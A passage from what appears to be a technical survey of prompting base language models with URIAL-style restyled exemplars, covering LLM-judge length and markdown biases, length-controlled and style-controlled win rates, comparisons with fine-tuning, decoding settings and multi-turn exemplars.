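No published study appears to have compared hedging with and without disclaimers in the exemplars. Kim and Kim used the right kind of prompt but changed a different part of it. A prompt writer could run a direct test with one open base model.

1. Make two versions of the prompt. One has URIAL's detective and torture answers with their closing warnings. In the other, a neutral closing sentence of the same length replaces each warning, so that the versions don't differ in length or in having an ending.
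2. Keep the preamble, the questions and the rest of each answer identical. If the preamble's safety sentences might hide the effect, repeat the test without them.
3. Collect harmless questions of two kinds, ordinary requests and XSTest's safe prompts, and report them separately. Before seeing any answers, have two people remove the questions that deserve a warning, such as how to deep-fry a turkey.
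4. Generate an answer to every question with both versions, and allow enough tokens for the model to finish.
5. Count the answers that contain at least one unneeded warning. Count full and partial refusals separately.
6. Run both versions on harmful requests too, to find out whether removing the warnings made the model less safe.

The fourth step matters because cutting off long answers would remove their closing warnings, which this test is meant to detect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a usable procedure for running a base model on XSTest, with plain speaker labels, eight sampled answers per prompt and a separate classifier for refusal and harm. In one of its conditions, 19% of the answers to safe prompts reached the length limit.

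Warnings can be counted automatically with fixed rules or an LLM judge. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses fixed rules to count hedging words and detect disclaimers. Such rules are fast and give the same result every time, but one that counts "may" or "could" would also flag ordinary factual sentences. *Jagged Judges* has an LLM judge label each answer as hedged or not, or rate its hedging from 1 to 5. The paper's definition of hedging includes opposing arguments and uncertainty, so the prompt would need rewriting to ask only about warnings that the question doesn't call for. The judge shouldn't know which version of the prompt produced an answer, and a person should check a sample of its labels.

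The number of questions depends on the size of the effect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of answers with an unneeded warning under the two versions. For a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions per version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

If the warnings raise the share from 10% to 20%, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 questions per version. XSTest's 250 safe prompts would be enough, provided the third step removes fewer than 50. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680 questions, and AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. The 10% starting point is a guess, so a small pilot should come first.

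Because both versions answer the same questions, a paired analysis, which compares the two answers to each question, usually needs fewer questions than the formula gives. Sampling several answers per question helps less than adding new questions, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. Errors by the judge increase the number of questions needed. If the judge catches 80% of the unneeded warnings and wrongly flags 5% of the clean answers, a true rise from 10% to 20% is measured as a rise from 12.5% to 20%, and the formula then gives about 375 questions per version.

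## Scoring answers when judges favour length and markdown

A rule or a simple label is enough to count warnings, but most claims about restyling depend on an LLM judge's ratings of whole answers. If the judge favours length and formatting for their own sake, a restyled prompt can score higher without producing more helpful answers.

### How a judge scores or compares answers

A judge can score answers in two ways. It can read a question, one answer and a written scale, then return a number, as Lin and colleagues had it do for just-eval-instruct. It can also read two answers to the same question and name a winner or call a tie, as in AlpacaEval. In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both methods on spoken dialogue and found that they ranked the systems consistently, but reliably distinguished between systems only when the gaps were large.

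When judges compare two answers side by side, the order of the answers affects the verdict. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, showing each pair in both orders. On average, judges chose the first answer in both orders 15.0% of the time and the second answer in both orders 4.2% of the time. Swapping the order and averaging the verdicts cancels this effect, but it doesn't remove bias towards length and formatting, which stay with an answer wherever it appears.

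### The same content in markdown and in prose

Markdown is a plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type. To measure how much judges like it, a researcher needs pairs of answers that differ only in formatting. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 50 such pairs, on mathematics, coding, factual questions, instruction following and creative writing. Five judges compared each pair in both orders. Because the content was the same, the right verdict was always a tie. The bias score is

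b = (share of verdicts for markdown) − (share of verdicts for prose),

so 0 means no preference and +1 means that the judge always chose markdown. A judge that never calls a tie and scores +0.76 chooses markdown 88% of the time.

Two people also compared 30 of the pairs. The table includes their choices and a similar score for length. A positive length score means that the judge preferred the longer answer.

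| Judge | Markdown over prose (b) | Chose markdown on the 30 pairs | Longer over shorter (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | −0.04 |
| Two people | | 57% | |

Four of the five judges chose markdown much more often than the two people did, while GPT-4o chose it about as often as they did. The tests ran from April to June 2025, so newer judges may behave differently. Soumik didn't test GPT-4, which scored the ordinary questions in URIAL's evaluation, so the table can't show how much formatting raised URIAL's scores.

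The human figure of 57% is uncertain. One of the two people was Soumik, who knew what the study was about, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely above chance. The margin of error is about 13 points either way. Even if the true figure were 70%, the top of that range, the two Gemini judges and Claude would be well above it. Llama scored 73%, so its gap from the human figure could be noise.

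Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict reduced the preference for markdown from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik recommends removing the formatting before judging or telling the judge to disregard it. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither was among the nine strategies the study compared.

### Longer answers

For the length score, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer to each of 50 questions, then an expanded version meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Three judges tended to choose the longer answer, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one. With only 50 pairs, Claude's score of −0.12 is a difference of six verdicts. In 16 pairs, about a third, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the base answer. Soumik scored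 the pairs by actual length, so the base answer counted as the longer one in those cases.

The same judges could recognise when length was useful. When the study paired a full answer of about 485 words with a version cut to about 182, every judge chose the full one at least 88% of the time. A judge that chooses the longer answer is therefore not necessarily wrong.

Real answers from different models give a better idea of what happens on a benchmark. For each of 243 instructions, Mikhailov and colleagues collected answers from five models, and an annotator compared every pair. The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured length more than the annotators did. The largest difference was for GPT-4o-mini, which chose the longer answer 11.3 points more often than the annotators, while Phi-4-mini chose it 2.0 points less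 often.

When the annotator called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. A judge that ignored length would choose it about half the time. The figure covers only some of the comparisons, and one person labelled each pair before someone else reviewed it. In some of the ties, the longer answer may have been slightly better. Mikhailov and colleagues also note that length and content vary together in their data, so they can't isolate the effect of length.

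On overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer as often as the annotators did when the two lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 points more often when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. URIAL's answers on Llama-2-7B were more than twice as long as those from plain exemplars, so comparisons between restyled and plain exemplars fall into the second group. In English, the language of most restyling experiments, the judges chose the longer answer 61.4% of the time and the annotators 53.9%. Most of the English instructions came from AlpacaEval.

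The two studies found different length preferences for the same judges. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers on Soumik's pairs but favoured longer ones 6.6 points more than people did on the multilingual pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred longer answers on Soumik's pairs but favoured them only 2.8 points more than people did on the multilingual pairs. The most likely reason is that the studies measure different things. Soumik's longer answers mostly contained filler, whereas those in the multilingual study often contained more information, and that study compared the judges with people who also liked length. A judge's length preference in one study therefore can't be assumed to hold on another benchmark.

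Some judges show almost no preference for length. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks*, Mohanty, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had one of OpenAI's open models score answers about polymers from 1 to 7. The correlation between length and score was 0.03, 0.11 and 0.15 for the three models they checked, so length accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in scores. GPT-5's answers that earned a 7 averaged 92 words, compared with 143 for a 6 and 255 for a 5.

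This is good evidence that a judge need not reward length, but it doesn't carry over easily to chat. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer, which limits the credit that extra material can earn. A chat request for a murder-mystery twist, for example, has no reference answer. On questions outside the researchers' own benchmark, the polymer judge also scored GPT-4o's answers 1.14 points higher than human raters did on a five-point scale.

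### Correcting a win rate for length

If judges reward length, a researcher can estimate the size of the reward and subtract it. AlpacaEval does this with a method that Dubois and colleagues introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). They fit a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is whether the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the reference model's on instruction x:

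P(tested model wins on x) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ · γₓ )

- θ is the tested model's general advantage over the reference model.
- ΔL is the tested answer's length minus the reference answer's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference over all the instructions.
- φ is the reward for length, estimated from the judge's verdicts.
- γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ is how much difficulty affects the tested model compared with the reference model.
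- σ is the logistic function.

The tanh function maps its input to between −1 and 1, so one enormous answer can't dominate the fit. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as 0.96. Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled score by setting ΔL to zero, which removes the middle term, and averaging the resulting probabilities over the instructions. This score estimates how often the tested model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They report that the correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

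The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a restyled prompt wins 60% of its comparisons and the regression gives an average length effect of 0.30.

1. The odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, and the log-odds are ln 1.5 = 0.405.
2. Subtracting the length effect leaves 0.405 − 0.30 = 0.105.
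3. Converting back gives σ(0.105) = 0.526, a win rate of 52.6%.

The lead over an even split has fallen from 10 points to 2.6. On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, sampling error alone is about 3.5 points either way, so this prompt might not be better than its rival at all. (The example applies one average effect to the whole win rate, while the real method works instruction by instruction, so its result would differ slightly.)

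The length correction is most needed when a restyled prompt makes almost every answer much longer, but it is also least reliable then. The regression estimates φ by comparing instructions where the length gap is large with instructions where it is small. Few gaps are then near zero, so the score at ΔL = 0 is an extrapolation, and it is hard to separate the reward for length from the model's general advantage. A researcher can check for this by counting how many answers are within, say, 25% of the reference answer's length.

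### Correcting for formatting as well

The length-controlled score removes the reward for formatting only where formatting and length go together. In Soumik's study, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers but strongly preferred markdown, so a length correction would hardly change its verdicts on a heavily formatted answer.

The organisers of Chatbot Arena address this with style control. Their rankings come from a regression in which the difference between two models' ratings predicts who wins a vote. Style control adds four more predictors:

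log-odds(A beats B) = r_A − r_B + c₁·Δlength + c₂·Δheaders + c₃·Δlists + c₄·Δbold

Here r is a model's rating, and each Δ is a scaled difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headers, lists or bold passages. The regression estimates the ratings and the four c coefficients together, so wins explained by a model's style don't raise its rating.

If a regression of this kind also gave lists and bold text a combined effect of 0.20 in the invented example, the log-odds would fall from 0.105 to −0.095. The win rate would fall to 47.6%, making the restyled prompt slightly worse than its rival.

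Separate regression estimates for length and lists are unreliable when the answers come from restyled exemplars. These answers tend to be both long and full of lists, so there are too few long answers without lists to separate the two effects well. The total correction is usually more stable than the share assigned to each feature.

Chatbot Arena's style control removes a preference of human voters, whereas AlpacaEval's correction removes one held by a model judge. Whether either preference should be removed depends on the reason for it.

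### When the correction removes real quality

Length and lists can make an answer better. URIAL's renewable-energy answer is longer than the plain one mainly because it explains each source, so a reader would probably learn more from it. If the restyled prompt makes answers longer and the extra length helps the reader, comparing answers at equal length removes part of the prompt's benefit from the score. The length-controlled score estimates only how good the answers would be if the prompt hadn't changed their length.

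The human data partly support this objection. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators also favoured longer answers, choosing them 60.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the judges. In log-odds, these rates are 0.41 and 0.61, so by this rough measure the annotators' preference for length was about two-thirds as strong as the judges'. In Hindi, the annotators chose the longer answer 77.0% of the time, more often than the judges did.

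Subtracting only the third that people don't share, 0.10 instead of 0.30, gives a win rate of 57.6% in the example. This shouldn't replace the standard correction, because the two-thirds estimate comes from other models and questions, and people may also like longer answers for poor reasons. But it shows how much the result depends on what counts as bias. The 60% and the 52.6% are better read as the ends of a range, and a paper on restyling should report both.

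It is harder to tell whether a preference for markdown is a bias. When Soumik split the results by subject, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics (+1.00), but their preference fell to +0.25 and 0.00 respectively for creative writing. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing (−0.45). Separate lines make steps and formulas easier to follow, but not stories. Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to a real gain in readability for technical answers.

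Soumik also argues that the comparison with people shows that the preference is bias. The evidence is thin, because only two people judged 30 pairs spread over several subjects, and the published split by subject covers only the judges. If people also like lists in maths answers and dislike them in stories, an average of 57% could hide both preferences. A larger study with several readers per pair would help, preferably one that also timed how long readers took to find the answer. The split by subject suggests that prompt writers should be most cautious about correcting for the preference on technical questions and most suspicious of gains from lists on creative ones.

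### Whether six separate scores avoid the problem

Lin and colleagues argued that benchmarks based on a single overall win rate tend to favour longer outputs, and they built just-eval-instruct to score six aspects separately. The judge also explains each score, so a person can check its reasons. Longer answers didn't always score higher in their results. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.75 with answers of 154 words, while Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 4.67 with answers of 258 words. The models also differ in quality, so this comparison shows only that the scores depend on more than length.

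The multilingual study is a closer test because its annotators and judges marked each pair of answers on five criteria. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each group preferred the longer answer, adjusted for ties.

| Criterion | Annotators | Judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 65.4% | 66.8% | +1.4 |
| Naturalness | 59.4% | 65.9% | +6.5 |
| Truthfulness | 57.2% | 63.4% | +6.2 |
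| Safety | 51.0% | 57.2% | +6.2 |
| Overall quality | 67.8% | 71.0% | +3.2 |

Judging answers on separate criteria did not remove the preference for length. Of the first four rows, only relevance shows a smaller difference than overall quality. The difference for truthfulness is almost twice that for overall quality, even though a longer answer has more room for errors. On safety, the annotators called a tie 94.6% of the time, but the judges still leaned towards the longer answer. These judges compared pairs of answers, while GPT-4 scored URIAL's answers one at a time, so the size of the effect may differ.

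Some of URIAL's six scoring aspects reward what restyling adds. Longer answers should score higher on depth and friendlier ones on engagement, and those two scores make up a third of the average. Separate scores let a reader see whether a gain comes from depth or from factuality, which a win rate can't show, but this helps more with interpreting the bias than with removing it.

Detailed instructions may even increase the preference for length. Soumik tested a prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning with a rubric of five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning, and ran it with the answers in both orders. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised the length score for four of the five judges. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.14, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from +0.40 to +0.32. The judges scored each criterion and gave a verdict,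 but the study counted only the verdict. Listing completeness as a criterion may lead a judge to look for more material.

Lin and colleagues support their method with two human checks. In the first, people approved 94.1% of a sample of GPT-4's explanations. This is weak evidence that the scores are right, because judges can explain a bad verdict coherently. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read judges' explanations without seeing the question or the answers. In 87% of the cases where the judge had disagreed with the annotator, the readers could still tell which answer the judge had chosen.

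The second check is stronger. People compared pairs of answers, and their choices agreed with the GPT-based judgments 87.8% of the time, which is high. But agreement depends heavily on which pairs researchers choose and how they count ties. Soumik's judges, using the plain prompt, matched the human labels on MT-Bench only 58% to 66% of the time, on a sample where people had called 24% of cases ties.

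A judge that usually agrees with people can also have a consistent bias. Suppose people prefer the restyled answer in exactly half of 1,000 pairs, and a judge agrees with them on 878 pairs (87.8%) and disagrees on 122. If the disagreements split evenly, the judge also gives the restyled prompt 50%. If they all favour the longer, restyled answer, the judge gives it 62.2%, even though people consider the prompt no better. The direction of the disagreements therefore matters, and a researcher who has already collected human comparisons can check it by counting how often the judge chose the longer answer when people chose the shorter one.

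## How much the whole prompt gains, and how it compares with fine-tuning

URIAL's scores mostly don't follow the length of its answers, which suggests that LLM judges reward more than length. Lin and colleagues compared the full prompt with simpler prompts and with tuned versions of the same models on the 1,000 instructions of just-eval-instruct. The table gives the average of the six scores, each from 1 to 5, and the average answer length in words.

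| Model | Prompt or tuning | Average score | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Question template only | 2.90 | 162 |
| Llama-2-7B | Plain exemplars | 3.18 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7B | Retrieved exemplars | 3.72 | 157 |
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL | 4.33 | 200 |
| Llama-2-7B | Chat version | 4.47 | 247 |
| Mistral-7B | URIAL | 4.63 | 186 |
| Mistral-7B | Tuned version | 4.44 | 155 |
| Llama-2-70B | Question template only | 3.33 | 167 |
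| Llama-2-70B | URIAL | 4.74 | 171 |
| Llama-2-70B | Chat version | 4.67 | 258 |

The retrieved exemplars came from a collection of about 800,000 question-and-answer pairs.

Plain examples cut the 7B model's answers almost in half and still raised its score a little. With Llama-2-70B, URIAL raised the score by 1.41 points while making answers only about five words longer, and it narrowly beat the chat model, whose answers were about 50% longer than URIAL's. Without URIAL, some of the 70B model's 167 words were probably repetition or made-up questions, so similar length doesn't mean similar content. When URIAL beat the tuned Mistral model, URIAL's answers were about 20% longer.

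Replacing plain exemplars with URIAL raised the 7B model's average by 1.15 points. A third of that gain came from safety and a fifth from engagement, while clarity and factuality improved least. URIAL also adds a preamble, so this gain measures the effect of the whole prompt, not of restyling alone. The 7B chat model's small lead over URIAL came almost entirely from safety. On the other five aspects, the chat model averaged 4.36 and URIAL 4.34.

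AI2 also published wins, ties and losses against the tuned versions on AlpacaEval. On helpfulness, Llama-2-70B with URIAL beat the chat model on 35% of the instructions and lost on 22%, although its answers were 29% shorter. URIAL's lead was smaller with Llama-2-7B (42% to 37%) and Mistral-7B (32% to 29%). On factuality, URIAL lost slightly more often than it won with both 7B models and won as often as it lost with the 70B model.

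### The re-test on MT-Bench

Lin and colleagues built both the URIAL prompt and the benchmark, just-eval-instruct, and they tested only three base models. Zhao and colleagues extended the comparison to nine models on MT-Bench, the source of only 8% of just-eval-instruct's instructions. AI2 had already published most of the URIAL scores. Each table cell gives two scores out of 10, first for the base model with URIAL and then for the model maker's own tuned version.

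| Base model | First answer | Second answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 / 8.29 | 4.65 / 7.42 | 5.75 / 7.86 |
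| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

URIAL has the lower average score in all nine pairs. It scores higher on the first answer in only two, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best exemplars may vary by base model, which would put URIAL at a disadvantage on models released after Lin and colleagues chose its examples. The GPT-4 row warrants some caution because GPT-4 was also the judge.

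The gap depends on the kind of question. Llama-3.1-8B with URIAL came within 0.8 points of the tuned model on the humanities and science, but it was 2.1 points behind on coding, 2.8 on extracting information from a text and 3.3 on mathematics. Lin and colleagues had warned that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

Scores for the same model and prompt also differ between studies. Huang and colleagues measured Llama-2-70B with URIAL at 5.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.11 in the table. Their score for the chat model was also lower, at 6.31 against 7.20, but that drop was about half as large. The 7B models showed the same pattern. A harsher judge could explain the part of the drop that both models share. The rest may come from a different version of the prompt or a different method of choosing each token.

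### Decoding settings

Decoding settings are the rules for turning a model's probabilities into text. Three of them matter here.

- **Temperature** (T) controls how adventurous the choice is. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, its probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ / T). T = 0 is greedy decoding.
- **Top-p** restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. At p = 1 it excludes nothing.
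- **Repetition penalty** lowers the raw score of every token that has already appeared. The usual method divides a positive score by the penalty and multiplies a negative one by it.

URIAL's published code uses a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15 for MT-Bench. With that penalty, a token that has already appeared and has a raw score of 10 drops to about 8.7, which cuts its odds against an unused token by a factor of 3.7. MT-Bench's own defaults set the temperature by topic and apply no penalty.

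Zhao and colleagues found that these decoding settings account for much of URIAL's performance. With them, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without exemplars and 7.00 with the full URIAL prompt. The three exemplars and the preamble therefore added about 0.4 points out of 10, and the tuned model still scored a full point higher. The repetition penalty probably removes many failures that the exemplars would otherwise have to prevent.

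Temperature had the largest effect on the bare base model. With URIAL, nearly every combination of settings gave a similar score, except a temperature of 1 with top-p at 1, which lets improbable tokens through. The tuned model did about equally well under all of them. So the prompt also makes the base model's scores depend less on the sampling settings, a benefit that testing at one favourable setting would miss.

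Yang found that a few stylistic tokens narrow the range of a base model's output, which may explain this. In that experiment, Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, and a small tuned model supplied a single word whenever Llama's top choice had a low probability. Restyled exemplars may have the same effect by making the base model likely to choose the stylistic words itself. Random sampling is less likely to produce a bad answer when the range is narrow.

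The exemplars make a clear difference when answers are compared directly with a strong model's. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral-7B-v0.2 had a length-controlled win rate of 2.9% with no exemplars and 12.5% with three, under the same settings. Yet the base model without exemplars had a respectable score on MT-Bench. A judge scoring one answer at a time may be lenient towards a plain but adequate reply, while a direct comparison shows that the stronger model's answer is better.

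In tests of a restyled prompt, the base model needs the same temperature and penalty with and without exemplars. Otherwise, any effect of the settings will be attributed to the exemplars. These settings aren't standard even within the URIAL project, since AI2's example script for AlpacaEval uses a temperature of 0.3 and a penalty of 1.1.

### Why the second answer is worse

URIAL does worst on MT-Bench's second question, which usually depends on the first answer. GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on the first question and 5.04 on the second. Mistral-7B-v0.2 answered the second question slightly worse with URIAL than with no prompt, and adding more one-question exemplars made its second answers worse still.

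Zhao and colleagues blame the exemplars, which are all single exchanges. Each question in URIAL's prompt is unrelated to the one before it, so a base model that continues this pattern will tend to treat the user's follow-up as a new question, even when the user wants, say, a rewrite of the previous answer.

One tested fix had GPT-4o write a follow-up question and answer for each of URIAL's three exemplars. A second version kept those exemplars unchanged and added three new two-turn ones, with a line of text introducing each group.

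| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, first / second answer | Llama-3.1-8B, first / second answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 / 5.68 | 6.25 / 5.17 |
| URIAL | 6.99 / 5.55 | 6.95 / 5.31 |
| URIAL with follow-ups | 7.18 / 5.68 | 7.31 / 6.44 |
| URIAL plus three two-turn exemplars | 7.20 / 6.31 | 7.22 / 6.71 |
| Tuned version | 8.06 / 7.21 | 8.27 / 7.73 |

For Llama, the follow-ups closed nearly half of the gap to the tuned model on second answers, and first answers improved as well. Mistral gained little and only got back to its score with no prompt. The three extra exemplars helped both models more than the follow-ups did. Removing the announcing line lowered the second-answer scores from 6.31 and 6.71 to 5.88 and 6.43. Six two-turn exemplars were no better than three.

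If users will ask follow-up questions, the prompt should therefore include at least a few two-turn conversations. A gap of about a point remains, so examples probably won't remove the problem entirely.

### How many exemplars are worth adding

Lin and colleagues saw no overall benefit from using more than three examples. Zhao and colleagues did, using randomly chosen examples from SkillMix, a high-quality dataset. First-answer scores on MT-Bench rose up to about 20 or 30 examples and then levelled off, and for Llama-3.1-8B they fell slightly beyond 100. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 followed a similar curve.

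| SkillMix exemplars | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 | 13.2% | 15.2% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 15.5% |

A single exemplar gave Mistral three-quarters of the gain that ten gave it, and gave Llama nearly half. In tasks such as translation and classification, hundreds of examples can keep helping, because each one carries a little more information about the task. Zhao and colleagues think a model learns the style of the answers from these exemplars and gets too weak a signal to benefit from many more. Each added exemplar still lengthens the prompt. Mistral's 32,000-token window holds around 50 of them, so 20 take up about 13,000 tokens, compared with 1,011 for URIAL.

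A few carefully chosen exemplars can work about as well as many random ones. The researchers tried each of 100 candidates as a fourth exemplar after URIAL's three and kept the best. First-answer scores rose from 7.00 to 7.52 for Mistral and from 6.95 to 7.61 for Llama, about as high as the best scores with random exemplars. Fifth and sixth exemplars added 0.20 for Llama and nothing for Mistral.

Those gains are partly an artefact, because the researchers searched for the exemplars that did best on MT-Bench and then reported scores on the same questions, though with a different GPT-4 model as judge. On AlpacaEval, which the search did not use, the fourth exemplar raised Llama's score from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%. Exemplars found for Mistral in a similar search also gave mixed results on two other base models. With two of these exemplars added to URIAL, Mixtral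 scored 7.79, below the 8.28 it scored with URIAL alone.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

Comparing a prompted base model with a company-tuned one does little to show which method makes better use of a few examples, because company-tuned models have seen far more data than any prompt can hold. Zhao and colleagues instead used the same SkillMix examples for both methods, fine-tuning on between 3 and 4,000 of them and prompting with as many as would fit in the context window.

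On first answers, Mistral did almost equally well with prompting and fine-tuning up to 50 examples. Beyond that, no more examples fit in the prompt, while fine-tuning kept improving with more data. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was ahead between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. On second answers, fine-tuning improved results as the data grew, even though every training example was a single exchange, while adding examples to the prompt made the answers worse. Fine-tuning, unlike imitation of the prompt, apparently carried over to a kind of conversation that the examples didn't show.

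A small follow-up with 25 examples hints at why. Zhao and colleagues measured how much each method changed the base model's next-token predictions as it read a good answer. With URIAL, the difference from the base model fell to about zero after the first few tokens. After fine-tuning, even on three examples, it never fell that low. The prompt seems to act mainly at the start of an answer, which fits the evidence on openers. But the base model only had to continue a well-written answer, as in the token-shift study, so the test understates the difference.

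Huang and colleagues compared URIAL with fine-tuning on larger, ready-made datasets and tested more than chat. They used a memory-saving form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. These are their results for Llama-2-70B:

| Version | MT-Bench | Checkable instructions followed | Factual questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no prompt | 3.46 | 30.9% | 42.2% |
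| URIAL | 5.34 | 31.1% | 34.3% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples | 4.68 | 31.0% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 56,000 GPT-4 answers | 4.83 | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Chat model | 6.31 | 45.5% | 29.4% |

URIAL beat both fine-tuned versions on MT-Bench at this size. At 7B it only matched the LIMA version (3.35 to 3.36) and scored below the one tuned on 56,000 examples (4.02). The strongest evidence against replacing tuning with a prompt is in the middle column, which shows results on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. URIAL did no better than the bare model at 70B and did worse at 7B, with 20.6% against 26.5%. Example answers that always include a greeting, a list and a summary probably push the model towards that layout even when the user has asked for a different one. Tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples didn't help either, so learning to follow exact instructions seems to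 need much more data.

The order reverses on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The bare base model answered the most questions correctly, followed by URIAL and then the chat model. The scoring counts only the first sentence of each answer, so it penalises polite openers, but URIAL also greets the user and still scored higher than the chat model.

Restyled example answers do not help a model that already has the style. When Zhao and colleagues gave the URIAL prompt to the tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2, its score fell from 7.92 to 7.58 on first answers and from 7.18 to 6.48 on second answers.

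### Base models of 2025 and 2026

In the MT-Bench table, the gap between the tuned model and the base model with URIAL was usually wider for the newer version of a model. It grew from 0.09 points for Llama-2-70B to 2.34 for Llama-3-70B, and from 0.18 to 1.37 between the two Mistral versions. It narrowed slightly between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, from 2.11 to 1.87. Better tuning explains much of the widening. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, Meta's tuned model gained 1.54 points, while the base model with URIAL gained 0.10 on first answers and lost 1.52 on second answers.

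No one appears to have published the same test on a newer base model. The more recent evidence is indirect and mixed.

Some evidence suggests that base models now need less help with style. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compares sample outputs from base models and finds that Qwen3 breaks a task into coherent numbered lists, while Llama-3 tends to loop on generic definitions or echo the prompt. These are only a few examples, not a measurement. The tidy lists may also come from chatbot text in the training data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) can't rule out such text for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as relatively free of it. If chatbot text is the cause, a restyled prompt would add less, and the difference between "untuned" and "tuned" models would be less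 clear.

Comparisons can also go wrong when the two models receive different prompts. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions using the same format, on a narrow task unrelated to chat. Changing the format altered a tuned model's output labels as much as switching to a neighbouring model did. With the format fixed, tuning helped at some points and hardly at all at others, and at 32 billion parameters the tuned model did worse than the base model. Most of the comparisons above between URIAL and chat models let the format differ. One exception is the run in which Zhao and colleagues gave URIAL to the tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2, which scored 7.58 on first answers, still about 0.6 points above the base model with the same prompt.

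Other recent work suggests that tuning still does something a prompt can't. In *MedUPS* (2026), a study of uncommon medical cases, five exemplars that showed only the answer lowered the accuracy of every open model. The researchers think these exemplars led the models to give short answers with too little reasoning, much as plain exemplars halved the length of Llama-2-7B's answers. Versions trained for the task outperformed versions without that training at every number of exemplars. The starting models seem to have been tuned already, so the result parallels URIAL's case but doesn't test it.

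The closest evidence on recent base models comes from Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who tested Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. They could adapt these models to perform strongly on some tasks with as little as 151 kilobytes of added information, compared with about 4 kilobytes of text in URIAL's whole prompt. After the developers' own tuning, the models needed several orders of magnitude less added information to perform as well. For mathematics, translation and following instructions, then, a short prompt can be enough for a tuned model to perform well, but a 2025 base model still needs much more.

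## Finding out which stylistic features carry the gain

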